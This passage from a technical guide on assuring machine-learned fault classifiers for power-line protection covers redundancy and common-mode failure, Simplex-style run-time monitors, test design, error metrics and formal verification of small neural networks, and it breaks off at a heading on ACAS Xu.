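If a tenth of each channel's failures are shared, a pair in which either channel may trip the system misses needed trips eleven times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Nearly all of the pair's remaining failures are shared ones, so improving each channel separately would hardly help. The ranking of the two rules reverses for spurious trips, which roughly double if either channel may trip the system and become rare if both must agree and their errors are independent. Adding a third channel and requiring any two to agree reduces both missed and spurious trips.

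Schweitzer and colleagues calculated both errors for conventional transmission-line protection. They used fault trees, which multiply failure probabilities where several components must all fail to cause the error and add them where one failure is enough. The table gives the time during which each scheme could not clear a fault within six cycles (a tenth of a second at 60 Hz) and the average interval between spurious trips.

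| Scheme | Unavailable time, parts per million | Years between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 2,562 | 43 |
| Two, either may trip | 168 | 37 |
| Two, either may trip, with common-mode failures | 1,178 | 36 |
| Two of three, fully separate | 160 | 1,092 |
| Two of three, where two share power supply, channel and instrument transformers | 1,464 | 98 |

Schweitzer and colleagues calculated these figures, estimating some of the inputs from experience. For common-mode failures, which disable both schemes in the same way, they assumed that settings and design errors shared by both relays cause half as much unavailability as one relay's own settings errors, so the exact penalty depends on a guess. The floor of 160 parts per million is the allowance for breakers that receive the trip command but fail to interrupt the current, so better classifiers or more voting cannot reduce it.

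### Why two models fail together

Diversity has a fairly good record with conventional systems. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that experiments with diverse systems reduced the probability of failure on demand by one or two orders of magnitude on average. But programmers working from the same specification tend to misread the same ambiguous passages, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains. For trained models, the data set serves as the specification, and every model trained on it inherits its gaps.

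Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate two causes of shared error. Sometimes a model errs because of random choices during training, such as its starting weights, and another run on the same data may avoid the mistake. At other times the data contain no example of the case, and further runs don't help. If a kind of event makes up a fraction p of all events, a random sample of n events contains none of them with probability

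(1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 1,000 events has a 37% chance of containing no example of a fault that makes up one event in 1,000. In the worst case that Cohen and colleagues construct, every model trained on a sample without that fault will probably fail on it, no matter how many models are trained. Real classifiers may do better if the missing fault resembles one in the training data. But if the data come from a simulator that never generates high-resistance faults, no sample will contain one, however large it is.

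Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured the overlap in errors between neural networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Two versions of a convolutional network that differed in numerical precision misread 42 and 49 images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.2 images, but they gave the same wrong answer on 21. That is half of the better network's errors, five times the share assumed in the 1% example. Pairing a convolutional network with a simpler, fully connected one helped little, because the pairs still shared 40% to 56% of the convolutional network's errors.

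At β = 0.5, two channels that each miss 1% of demands together miss about 0.5%, so the second model only halves the missed trips. That β comes from digit images, which are very different from relay signals, and nobody should use it in a safety calculation. But *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), an assessment of a digital reactor-trip system, gives a similar β for software, 0.568, and 0.123 for hardware, in a design with many identical software copies. Those values come from scoring the design's features, not from counting failures.

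In one experiment, splitting the training data between two networks was no more accurate than training one network on all of it. Doran and Reif trained two networks of the same design on different halves of the images and added their scores. The pair classified 99.57% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.58% for a single network trained on all the images.

Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee independence either. Schweitzer and colleagues note that relay makers often use the same brands of components. They also expect more settings errors when engineers have to learn two products. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models from different providers give the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

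An auditor should ask how many test demands both channels missed, how many only one missed, and how many neither missed. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, use such counts to bound what voting can achieve. The share of cases the system gets right can't exceed the share that at least one version gets right, because voting can't correct an error that all versions make. The most promising pairing is probably a classifier and a conventional relay that use different physical quantities from different sensors, though both may still miss a fault that barely disturbs any signal.

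### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also let an untrusted function act until a simpler one detects a problem. This method is called run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. In Simplex, a monitor watches an unverified, high-performance controller and switches to a simple, verified one when the system approaches an unsafe condition. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not do the same job. For example, an autopilot might fly an elaborate route, while its backup can only climb away from the ground.

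ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out such a design, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It has four components that engineers must assure to the level required by the safety assessment:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data;
- a safety monitor, which compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold;
- a switch, which selects the output that the aircraft will use;
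- a recovery function, which keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

The "complex function" that the monitor and recovery function supervise, such as a neural network, can remain unassured. Designers derive the trigger threshold from the limits the aircraft must not cross, and they must leave enough margin for the recovery function to work. ASTM counts a condition as covered only if both the monitor and the recovery function can handle it.

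Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that Simplex can give the untrusted controller only as much freedom as the backup's certified region allows. This region is the set of states from which the backup provably returns the system to safety. If engineers can certify only a small region, the monitor has to intervene early and often.

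Simplex fits a learned protective controller well when a trip always leads to a safe state. On a conveyor, the recovery function stops the belt, and the monitor can trigger it whenever the classifier's output is late, missing or out of range. On a power line, neither tripping nor blocking a trip is safe by default. Blocking the classifier's trip may leave a fault burning, while tripping without a fault may overload the neighbouring lines. To choose correctly, the monitor must detect whether a fault exists, which is what engineers installed the classifier to do. If a simple verified rule could do this, they wouldn't need the classifier. The covered region is therefore likely to exclude the faults that justified a learned model.

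A monitor also has less time to intervene. An autopilot usually goes wrong through a series of commands, so a monitor can detect the aircraft drifting towards a limit, but a single wrong trip opens the breaker at once. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), a paper on cyber-physical systems (CPS), relaxes the requirement for a backup verified in advance by relying on verification at run time, but someone still has to define "safe" in a form that a computer can check.

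Where no safe recovery exists, designers can at least limit the damage from a wrong trip. They might let the classifier open only one breaker, or block it from tripping again until an engineer has examined the first trip. The block would prevent a run of spurious trips, but the conventional relays would have to handle any faults that occurred while it was in place.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

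A classifier normally assigns every input to one of its classes, even an input unlike anything in its training data. Designers can add a detector that rejects such inputs. A common method measures how far an input's features x lie from their training average μ, allowing for their usual spread and correlation Σ:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The detector rejects the input if d exceeds a limit. Another method trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar signals, and rejects any signal that the network rebuilds badly. A method that needs less computation uses the margin between the classifier's best and second-best classes. Doran and Reif found that requiring a larger margin in their digit network reduced wrong answers only slightly and increased the number of images labelled "uncertain".

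Such a detector is itself a classifier with a threshold, and the auditor has to establish how often it accepts unfamiliar inputs and how often it rejects familiar ones. The first rate is especially hard to measure, because a test can include only the unfamiliar inputs that somebody thought of.

A detector that sends the inputs it rejects to a conventional relay can make the system miss more demands. Suppose 2% of demands are unfamiliar, and the classifier alone misses half of those and 0.1% of the rest, or about 1.1% overall. The relay misses 30% of unfamiliar demands and 10% of familiar ones. If the detector rejects 80% of unfamiliar demands and 5% of familiar ones, and the errors are otherwise unrelated, the system misses about 1.3% of demands. The detector would reduce misses only if it rejected fewer than about 3.3% of familiar demands.

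The result would be worse if a rejection blocked the trip. Faults are rare and look nothing like normal running, so a detector fitted mostly to normal signals may reject the inputs on which the classifier should act. The auditor should ask for the detector's rejection rate on real demands as well as on normal operation.

### Failed sensors, lost messages and late decisions

Voting gives little protection if every channel reads the same faulty sensor. A network still returns a score when one of its inputs is dead, and the score may look ordinary. ASTM's input manager therefore checks whether independently measured quantities are consistent. On a power line, for instance, the three phase currents should add up to the measured neutral current. The design must also specify what the system does when a check fails, because defaulting to a trip causes spurious trips and defaulting to no trip causes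 missed ones.

The same choice arises when the relays at the two ends of a line lose contact. In a permissive scheme, a relay that sees a fault near or beyond the far end trips only if the other relay sends permission, so a dead channel can cause a missed trip. In a blocking scheme, the relay trips unless the other relay sends a block, so a dead channel can cause a spurious trip. Schweitzer and colleagues calculate that the blocking scheme is unavailable for 2,122 parts per million of the time, compared with 2,562 for the permissive scheme, but trips needlessly once every 21 years instead of once every 43. The comparison isn't quite even because the blocking scheme uses a less reliable channel.

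Duplicate networks can conceal such a loss. McDonald, Dolezilek and Dolezilek (2020) say in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that protection communications may be out for at most 15 ms at a time. They criticise two common protocols that send every message twice, because these have no standard way to report that one path has failed. The network therefore appears to work until the other path fails too.

Designers need to guarantee that, even in the worst case, sensing, classifying, monitoring, switching and actuating together finish within the time available to prevent harm. If both channels must agree, the slower one determines the delay. An average response time is weak evidence of the worst case, and even a long series of measurements may leave out the slowest conditions. The timing test on the EXL-50U tokamak, for example, left out the first 200 ms of operation. Designers can add a watchdog, a separate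 timer that starts a preset action when no fresh output arrives. That action can be a trip on a conveyor, but handing over to a conventional relay would make more sense on a power line.

### Hidden failures

A hidden failure is a defect that no test or alarm reveals before the equipment has to operate. On 1 November 2019, a power-line fault in São Paulo stayed energised for 110 seconds because the main breaker failed to open and its backup did not operate in time. McDonald and colleagues suggest that someone may have disabled the backup's trip circuit for a test and forgotten to restore it. WECC attributes 17 misoperations in 2024, or 8% of the total, to similar errors that staff left in the equipment.

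Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that hidden failures hardly affect redundant protection, but they assumed that such failures disable a relay for only ten millionths of the time. They reasoned that hidden failures must be rarer than known ones. Rarity is only part of the matter, because a known failure gets repaired within days and a hidden one lasts until a test or a demand exposes it. If hidden failures occur at rate λ and engineers test every T years, the average unavailability is about

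λT / 2

If the channel is tested every two years, keeping its unavailability to ten parts per million would mean no more than one hidden failure in 100,000 years, unless something else revealed the failure sooner. A channel that had a hidden failure every 50 years would be unavailable 2% of the time, twenty times the whole allowance for a PFD of 0.001. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.08%.

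A learned controller can also fail silently in ways of its own. A server may load an old version of the model after a restart, a constant may replace a disconnected signal, or staff may leave the trip output disconnected after a period of shadow operation. To find these defects, testers can inject recorded fault signals at the sensor terminals and check that the trip command reaches the breaker in time. But replaying the same recordings every month tests only the wiring and software, so it won't reveal kinds of fault that the model never learned to recognise.

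## Testing the classifier on simulated and recorded events

Before an owner approves a learned controller, testers run the classifier on events that its developers did not use in training, count its missed and spurious trips, and measure its delays. Arranging the test data carelessly can make a poor classifier look nearly perfect.

### Stating the task and the operating domain

*A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026) sets out seven dimensions that a study must specify before anyone can interpret its error rates. The table applies them to the detector study that used PROTECT-90, the data set from the simulated 90 kV line.

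| Dimension | What the tester specifies | Detector study on the 90 kV line |
|---|---|---|
| Protection objective | The decision the model makes | Whether a fault exists, but not on which line |
| Physical system | The network, its conditions and the source of the data | One simulated double-circuit line, with fault resistances up to 10 ohms |
| Measurements | The signals the model receives | 48 ideal, synchronised voltages and currents from eight relay locations |
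| Timing | The window and the interval between decisions | A 20 ms window and a decision every 2.5 ms |
| Targets and valid samples | The labels and the exclusions | Fault or no fault, leaving out the 20 ms after a fault clears |
| Training and validation | How the data are divided | By whole episode, in five groups |
| Outputs | The results to report | Both errors, the delay and a breakdown by condition |

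As the first row shows, these detectors indicate only that there is a fault somewhere on the double-circuit line. A relay has to select which breaker to open, so this limits what the study can show.

Oelhaf and colleagues advise utilities to freeze the task, the physical scope, the available signals and the time limit before anyone develops a model. The utility then sets acceptance criteria for normal, degraded and critical conditions. If these were left open until after development, a developer could narrow the claimed operating domain to only the conditions in which the model did well.

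A good score on one task is weak evidence of a good score on another, even with the same data. In a trial of the framework on PROTECT-90, a small neural network identified the type of fault with a score of 0.991 out of 1, but its estimates of the fault's position were wrong by 10.2% of the line's length on average. The trial also used only the 80 ms on either side of each fault, and took the time of the fault from the simulator's records. A relay in service has no such record, so another function would first have to detect the fault. An auditor should check whether any test gave the classifier information it would not have in service.

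### Splitting the data by event

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model before the test. It is easy to cause by accident when windows overlap. Suppose a tester shuffled all the windows from the 90 kV simulations and put 80% of them in the training set. Neighbouring windows share seven-eighths of their samples. The chance that both neighbours of a test window stayed out of training is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test windows would have a near copy in the training data, so a classifier could score well by memorising that data.

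The remedy is to put all of an event's windows on the same side of the split, as Oelhaf and colleagues did in the detector study. Preparing the data can also leak information from the test events into training, so a developer who rescales each signal by its average and spread must compute both from the training events alone. When there are few events, the framework recommends holding out one group at a time and checking that every class still appears in the test set.

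Splitting the data by event supports claims only about new events from the same plant and period. A classifier that will run next year needs test events from a later period than its training events, as the live discharges on EXL-50U showed. If the owner wants to install the classifier at other substations, the tester should hold out all events from some substations during training. To claim that the classifier handles faults of higher resistance than those in training, the tester needs a separate test set of such faults.

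### Fixing the threshold without the test data

Choosing the alarm threshold after seeing the test scores can make a classifier look better than it will be in service. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) avoids this by dividing recorded discharges into four parts: 60% for training the models, 10% for setting the alarm threshold, 10% for choosing between versions of a model, and 20% used only for the final test.

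Even a properly chosen threshold may produce more false trips on new data than its limit allows. In the detector study, Oelhaf and colleagues set thresholds to meet their 0.1% limit on false trips for 60 combinations of detector, data split and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). On the test episodes, 17 of the 60 exceeded the limit, the worst by a factor of 1.9. They did not correct these results, because doing so would have required using the test data. An owner with a firm limit on false trips should therefore set the threshold to meet a stricter one.

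### Scoring both errors

Many studies summarise a classifier with one number, the area under the curve of true positive rate T against false positive rate F, which came to 0.924 for the EXL-50U classifier. Its full name is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC):

AUC-ROC = ∫ T dF, from F = 0 to F = 1

The area under the ROC curve (AUC-ROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fault window scores higher than a randomly chosen fault-free one, counting ties as half. Most of this area is irrelevant to protection. If a detector may trip falsely in at most 0.1% of fault-free windows, only the part of the curve with a false-positive rate up to 0.001 matters, and that part can add at most 0.001 to the area. A detector that found no faults within this limit and every fault just beyond it would still have an AUC-ROC of 0.999.

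In the detector study, Oelhaf and colleagues compared three trained models on the 9,022 simulated faults. Gradient-boosted trees (an ensemble of decision trees) and logistic regression (a linear model) both used 304 features that engineers had defined, such as the peak of each signal, while a convolutional network used the raw waveforms. As a baseline, they added a simple fixed formula that measures imbalance between the three phase currents. All four had the same 0.1% limit on false trips.

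| Detector | AUC-ROC | Missed windows, established fault | Missed windows, fault onset | False trips per window after clearing | Episodes with a false trip after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 0.138% | 11.3% |
| Convolutional network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 0.122% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 0.164% | 16.8% |
| Sequence-current reference | 0.96966 | 38.3% | 99.97% | 0.161% | 19.1% |

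All three trained models have an AUC-ROC above 0.999, but logistic regression misses about 280 times as many windows of an established fault as the boosted trees. The convolutional network misses five times as many windows as the boosted trees at onset, when the 20 ms window contains only a small part of the fault, though the two appear equal on established faults.

All four detectors have a much higher false-trip rate per episode than per window. After clearing, false trips occur in 0.12% to 0.16% of windows but affect 11% to 19% of episodes. The missed-trip rate can be lower per episode than per window, because a detector that misses some windows may still catch the fault in time. Logistic regression missed 1.99% of windows but failed to call for a trip within 40 ms in only 0.23% of eligible episodes, or about 20 faults out of 8,618. An auditor needs the episode rates for both errors and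 needs to know whether the detector keeps calling for the trip until the breaker opens.

The best model depends on the limit set for false-trip windows. When Oelhaf and colleagues tightened that limit from 0.1% to 0.01% of windows, the share of episodes with a false trip after clearing fell from 11.3% to 1.6% for the boosted trees, but their missed windows rose from 0.007% to 0.195%. The convolutional network missed only 0.039% at the 0.01% limit, so it was the better choice there. At 0.001% the trees were ahead again, missing 1.6% against the network's 3.1%, but this comparison is weak because each threshold was based on at most three false windows. Still, an owner who chooses a model before setting the failure targets could easily choose the wrong one.

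These results don't show that trained detectors outperform conventional protection. The reference formula responds only to differences between the phases, so it missed 98.6% of windows in balanced three-phase faults. A real relay would combine it with other functions. Oelhaf and colleagues also tested a stronger conventional method, a standard calculation using data from both ends of the line. It located faults with an average error of 5.4% of the line's length, compared with 9.7% for a convolutional network on the same windows, but it had the advantage of also receiving the line's exact electrical parameters, the faulted line and the type of fault.

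### Scoring the delay against a deadline

Average delays can mislead because they leave out the events that the classifier never detects. The sequence-current reference had a median delay of 10.2 ms, but it did not signal a trip within 40 ms in a quarter of eligible episodes. These delays also exclude the time taken by signal filtering, communication, computation and the breaker. A more useful figure is the share of all hazardous events in which the trip comes before a stated deadline.

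Koshizuka and Yaguchi scored disruption alarms this way on recorded discharges from three tokamaks: EAST in China, and DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod in the United States. None of their models controlled a machine. An alarm had to come at least 40 ms before the disruption, a deadline based on the minimum time needed by the mitigation system of ITER, the large international tokamak. Only one timely alarm per disruption could count as correct. Late alarms, repeated alarms and alarms in normal discharges all counted as false.

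They combined the two kinds of error in an F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of missed hazards. The score is 1 if there are no errors. With thresholds set so that about 1% of normal discharges would trigger an alarm, the best models averaged 0.78 on EAST, 0.38 on DIII-D and 0.31 on C-Mod.

Earlier results on the same kind of data looked much better, partly because of how they were scored. One network design had achieved an AUC of about 0.97 on C-Mod in a test that used a single score per discharge, taken 40 ms before its end. A brief rise in the score midway through a normal discharge would have tripped a live controller, but this test would not have counted it as a false alarm. Koshizuka and Yaguchi scored the whole discharge. Their version of the network typically gave its successful alarms more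 than a second ahead on DIII-D and EAST, but its scores also rose early in discharges that never disrupted. They also changed the training, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

Random choices in training greatly affected performance. On DIII-D, three copies of the same network, trained on the same discharges with different seeds, had F1 scores of 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61. The average of these scores describes the training method, but the owner will install only one copy. The auditor should test that exact copy and check that the same file goes into service.

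The recordings in the test sets also contain very little normal operation, with 2.6 hours for EAST, 1.4 hours for DIII-D and less than seven minutes for C-Mod. By the 3/r rule, even a test with no false alarms could show only that the false-alarm rate was below about 28 per 24 hours of plasma on EAST and about 630 on C-Mod. That may be enough to compare models, but it could not support a strict limit on spurious trips.

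### Moving a classifier to another relay

A utility that has tested a classifier at one relay may want to copy it to others. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) examines such copying on a simulated 110 kV network with eight line relays at three buses, the junctions where lines meet. For each relay, the researchers trained a small neural network on local signals, fixed its threshold at that relay, and tested it at all eight relays using the same held-out simulations.

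The average F1 score hardly changed, from 0.730 at the home relay to 0.734 at the others, because a rise in false positives offset a fall in missed windows. The false positive rate rose from 8.8% of fault-free windows to 34.1%, while missed windows fell from 39.9% to 31.8%. Much of the rise in false positives came from models trained at the middle bus.

| Where the model was trained and tested | False positives | Missed fault windows |
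|---|---|---|
| Same relay | 8.8% | 39.9% |
| Another relay at the same bus | 9.6% | 38.5% |
| Between bus 1 and bus 3 | 13.2% | 40.5% |
| Trained at bus 1 or 3, tested at bus 2 | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| Trained at bus 2, tested at bus 1 or 3 | 67.0% | 16.6% |

The F1 score looks stable here because faults make up 68% of the windows in the data. A device that always reported a fault would score about 0.81 on this data, higher than the trained network. If faults made up 1% of windows and the error rates stayed the same, the score would be about 0.12 at the home relay and 0.04 elsewhere. On a real line, where faults are far rarer than that, the rise in false positives would matter more than any other result in the table.

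Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues warn against applying the size of the effect to other models. Their model is a deliberately simple baseline that takes raw signals without rescaling, and it has the hard task of detecting a fault anywhere in the power network from one relay's measurements. It misses two in five fault windows even at the location where it was trained, which is too many for practical use. They also chose thresholds that weight both error rates equally, which is better suited to comparison than to protection. Better models may transfer better between locations, but the study gives an auditor good reason to demand a separate test for each location and to refuse an F1 score as evidence.

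### Degrading the measurements

Real sensors are noisy, their clocks drift, and they sometimes fail. A tester can add these defects to test signals one at a time and measure how quickly performance declines. Oelhaf and colleagues trained two models on clean PROTECT-90 signals and then tested them on signals with added noise, timing errors between relays, and clipped currents. The clipping roughly imitates saturation, in which a current transformer's magnetic core can no longer follow a large current.

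The neural network was more robust at identifying the type of fault, and the boosted trees were more robust at locating it. When identifying the type, the network's score fell only from 0.991 to 0.959 in the worst case, while the trees' score fell from 0.745 to 0.274 under heavy noise. When locating the fault, the network's average error rose from 10.2% to 24.4% of the line's length, while the trees' error rose from 14.8% to 20.6%. A tester therefore can't infer robustness from accuracy on clean signals, or from robustness at another task.

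In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025) removed signals from simulations of the same kind of line. Losing one of the three phases reduced the fault-type score from 0.99 to between 0.85 and 0.87, but losing every voltage signal or every current signal made almost no difference. This is probably because fault types differ in the phases they involve, and either the voltages or the currents alone can show which phases those are. Without voltages, however, the average error in locating the fault rose from 7.8% to 20.6%. Dropouts of up to 20 ms in a 50 ms window had little effect on either task. Reducing the sampling rate from 6,400 to 400 samples a second also had little effect on fault-type identification.

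Oelhaf and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the network for each kind of loss. Testing a network retrained without voltages shows how much information the currents contain, but not how a controller in service would perform after a voltage sensor fails, because that controller would keep its old weights. Retraining seems likely in at least some cases, because a lower sampling rate changes the number of inputs.

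Neither robustness test measured the trip decision. An auditor should repeat both tests on the frozen controller, including during normal operation, and report missed and spurious trips separately. When a voltage sensor fails and its signal suddenly drops to zero, the drop can look like a nearby short circuit, and a classifier that trips on it would cause a spurious trip each time.

### Simulated and recorded events

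Nearly all these results come from simulations, which is typical of the field. Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed 119 studies published between 2020 and 2024 and found that only 19 (16.0%) used real-world data. More than half of the 119 studies did not state the sampling frequency, and 23.5% reported no performance measure beyond general statements of accuracy.

Simulation lets the tester choose each fault's location and resistance, know exactly when it began, and produce thousands of cases. But simulated signals are often too clean. Oelhaf and colleagues note that many data sets leave out background noise and switching events, and a classifier that has never been exposed to them may trip when they occur.

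Field recordings of faults are hard to get. Utilities keep them confidential, and many store them in poorly documented proprietary systems. Faults are rare, recorders sometimes fail during them, and expert labelling is expensive and may be wrong. Archives can also be biased. Many recorders save a waveform only when a conventional trigger operates, so archives may contain few of the faults that conventional relays miss, which are the ones that justify a learned controller. When the start of a fault is unknown, testers may use the time at which the old relay tripped instead, so the test partly measures agreement with that relay.

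Simulation is the only practical way to collect enough events that require a trip to measure missed trips, while recordings and shadow operation give better evidence about spurious trips. A tester can also use recordings to check the simulator, by simulating each recorded event as closely as possible and comparing the classifier's scores on the recording and the simulation. If the scores differ widely, the error rates from simulation probably do not apply to that plant.

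### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

Most published tests run the classifier as a program on stored files. A hardware-in-the-loop test runs it on the actual device, connected to a simulator that calculates the grid's behaviour in real time. The test proceeds in a loop:

1. The simulator computes the voltages and currents at the relay's location.
2. Amplifiers reproduce them at the relay's input terminals.
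3. The relay samples the signals, runs the classifier and, if the score exceeds the threshold, closes its trip contact.
4. The simulator detects the closed contact and opens the simulated breaker.
5. The simulator computes how the grid responds, and the cycle continues.

This test measures the delays between the input filter and the output contact, which a test on files leaves out. It also shows what happens after the trip, such as whether neighbouring lines overload or the relay trips again when the line recloses.

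The grid is still simulated, however. Oelhaf and colleagues consider such tests useful for showing real-time performance but limited as evidence of robustness to real disturbances, and recommend combining them with real fault recordings. Engineers usually store these recordings in the standard COMTRADE file format, and test equipment can play them into the relay. A recording cannot respond to the relay. If the classifier trips 10 ms earlier than the original relay did, the playback continues unchanged. Replays are therefore good evidence about the classifier's first decision, but the tester needs the closed loop to assess what follows.

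### Choosing rare and near-miss cases

A random sample of events consists mostly of easy ones, so testers should add difficult cases, including harmless events that resemble faults. Oelhaf and colleagues name four that PROTECT-90 lacks: the inrush of current when a transformer is energised, the switching of capacitor banks, the starting of large motors, and power swings, in which the flow of power oscillates after a disturbance. The cross-relay study also left out switching events. This is a serious gap for the boosted trees in the detector study, because their features include sudden changes between samples and high-frequency energy, both of which switching can also produce.

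The spurious-trip target determines how many such cases to run. Suppose the hypothetical transformer is energised four times a year, and its owner allots the whole allowance of 0.05 spurious trips per year to inrush. The classifier may then trip on at most 1.25% of energisations. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 239 test energisations without a false trip. These should vary in the moment of switching and the magnetism left in the core, since both affect the size of the inrush.

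Real faults that barely disturb the signals are also difficult to detect. In the detector study, all three trained models missed most often in the quarter of faults with the highest resistance, even though the maximum was only 10 ohms. Logistic regression missed 4.8% of windows in faults between one phase and ground, but 0.2% in faults between two phases and ground. Single-phase faults are the most common kind on most overhead lines, so the model's average miss rate could be too low if the simulations contained too few of them. Tests that deliberately include many hard cases overstate the miss rate unless the results are weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in service.

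Testers can also search for the fault resistance at which the classifier's decision changes. If the classifier detects a fault of 10 ohms but misses the same fault at 1,000 ohms, they can try the midpoint and keep halving the interval that contains the change. Ten simulations locate the change to within about one ohm, and the owner can then set the limit of the operating domain well below it. This method is reliable only if the decision changes once between the two starting values. A trained classifier might miss a fault at 200 ohms and detect it again at 300, so testers should also sample the range below the limit.

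## Proving properties of the network mathematically

Even a very large test covers few of the inputs a classifier could receive. The EXL-50U network reads 160 numbers at a time, 20 samples from each of eight signals. Testing every combination of just the highest and lowest values of each number within a noise band would take 2¹⁶⁰ runs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Formal verification instead proves that the decision holds for every input in a stated region. If the claim is false, the verifier (the program that attempts the proof) can often find a counterexample, an input on which the network decides wrongly.

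### From a requirement to a property

A property combines an input region D with a condition on the output. For a score f(x) and threshold θ, a dependability property is

f(x) > θ for every x in D

Here D could be every window in which the current exceeds a stated level and the noise on each sample stays within a stated bound. A security property requires f(x) ≤ θ throughout a region of normal operation. An auditor needs both kinds of property, because a classifier that always trips satisfies every dependability property.

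Monotonicity properties compare two inputs. For example, if the current rises and nothing else changes, the score must not fall. An overcurrent relay has this property by design, but training does not guarantee that a network will have it.

The simplest region is a box, which gives each sample its own range. A box around a recorded fault works for studying noise, but it includes many jagged signals that no power line would produce and leaves out the same fault at a different phase angle. Engineers can instead verify the network together with a generator that builds its input signal from a few physical parameters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an aircraft taxiing controller in which four numbers determine the camera image the controller receives. For a relay, the parameters could be the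 fault's resistance, location and angle. The proof then covers only waveforms that the generator can produce.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose a small network has two scaled measurements, x₁ and x₂, as inputs and trips when its score is positive:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25

The function max(0, z), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. The network must trip whenever x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

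Bound propagation carries ranges through the network instead of single values. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Here, both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 range from 0.3 to 0.7, so h₁ and h₂ do too. The score then lies between 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.25 = −0.15 and 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.65. This range includes negative and positive values, so it doesn't establish whether the score has the same sign for all these inputs.

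The range is too wide because it pairs the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. The lowest h₁ needs x₁ = 0.9 and the highest h₂ needs x₁ = 1.1, which cannot both be true. Exact analysis keeps the formulas. Both neurons are positive throughout the region, so

score = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.25 = 1.25 − 2x₂

The two x₁ terms cancel, and the score lies between 0.05 and 0.45, so the network trips for every input in the region. With x₁ in the same range, the network trips as long as x₂ stays below 0.625. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.65 the score is −0.05, so that input would be a counterexample if the region were widened to include it.

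### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one separately, a method called branch and bound. In the example, halving the range of x₁ raises the interval method's lower bound from −0.15 to −0.05. Splitting the range into four pieces raises the bound to exactly 0, and eight pieces raise it to 0.025, which proves the trip without the exact formula.

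Splitting the inputs becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, so verifiers for larger networks often split on neurons instead. Suppose x₁ may now fall as low as 0.5. The input to each neuron then ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, so either neuron may be on (positive) or off (zero). Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.45. Linear bound propagation does better by enclosing each undecided neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

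αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

With α = 0.875 the x₁ terms cancel again, and the lower bound on the score rises to −0.0125. That narrowly fails, so the verifier splits on h₂:

- If h₂ is off, the score is h₁ + 0.25, which is at least 0.25.
- If h₂ is on, then h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Because h₁ is never less than x₁ − x₂, the score is at least 1.25 − 2x₂, or 0.05.

Both cases end in a trip, so the proof is complete. It has two cases instead of four because the verifier did not need separate cases for h₁ being on and off.

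In the worst case, n undecided neurons give 2ⁿ combinations to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds usually make it unnecessary to check most of them. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. In VNN-COMP 2026, one tool settled all 18 queries on an image network with 138 million parameters, though some queries allowed only one pixel to change. Another benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

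Larger networks of similar design tend to be harder to verify. In one comparison of image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues include, widening a network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%. But a verifier could prove the answer correct under small disturbances for only 60.3% of test images, down from 66.0%, and the share of queries that ran out of time rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. An owner who wants proofs may have to accept a slightly less accurate network.

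### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

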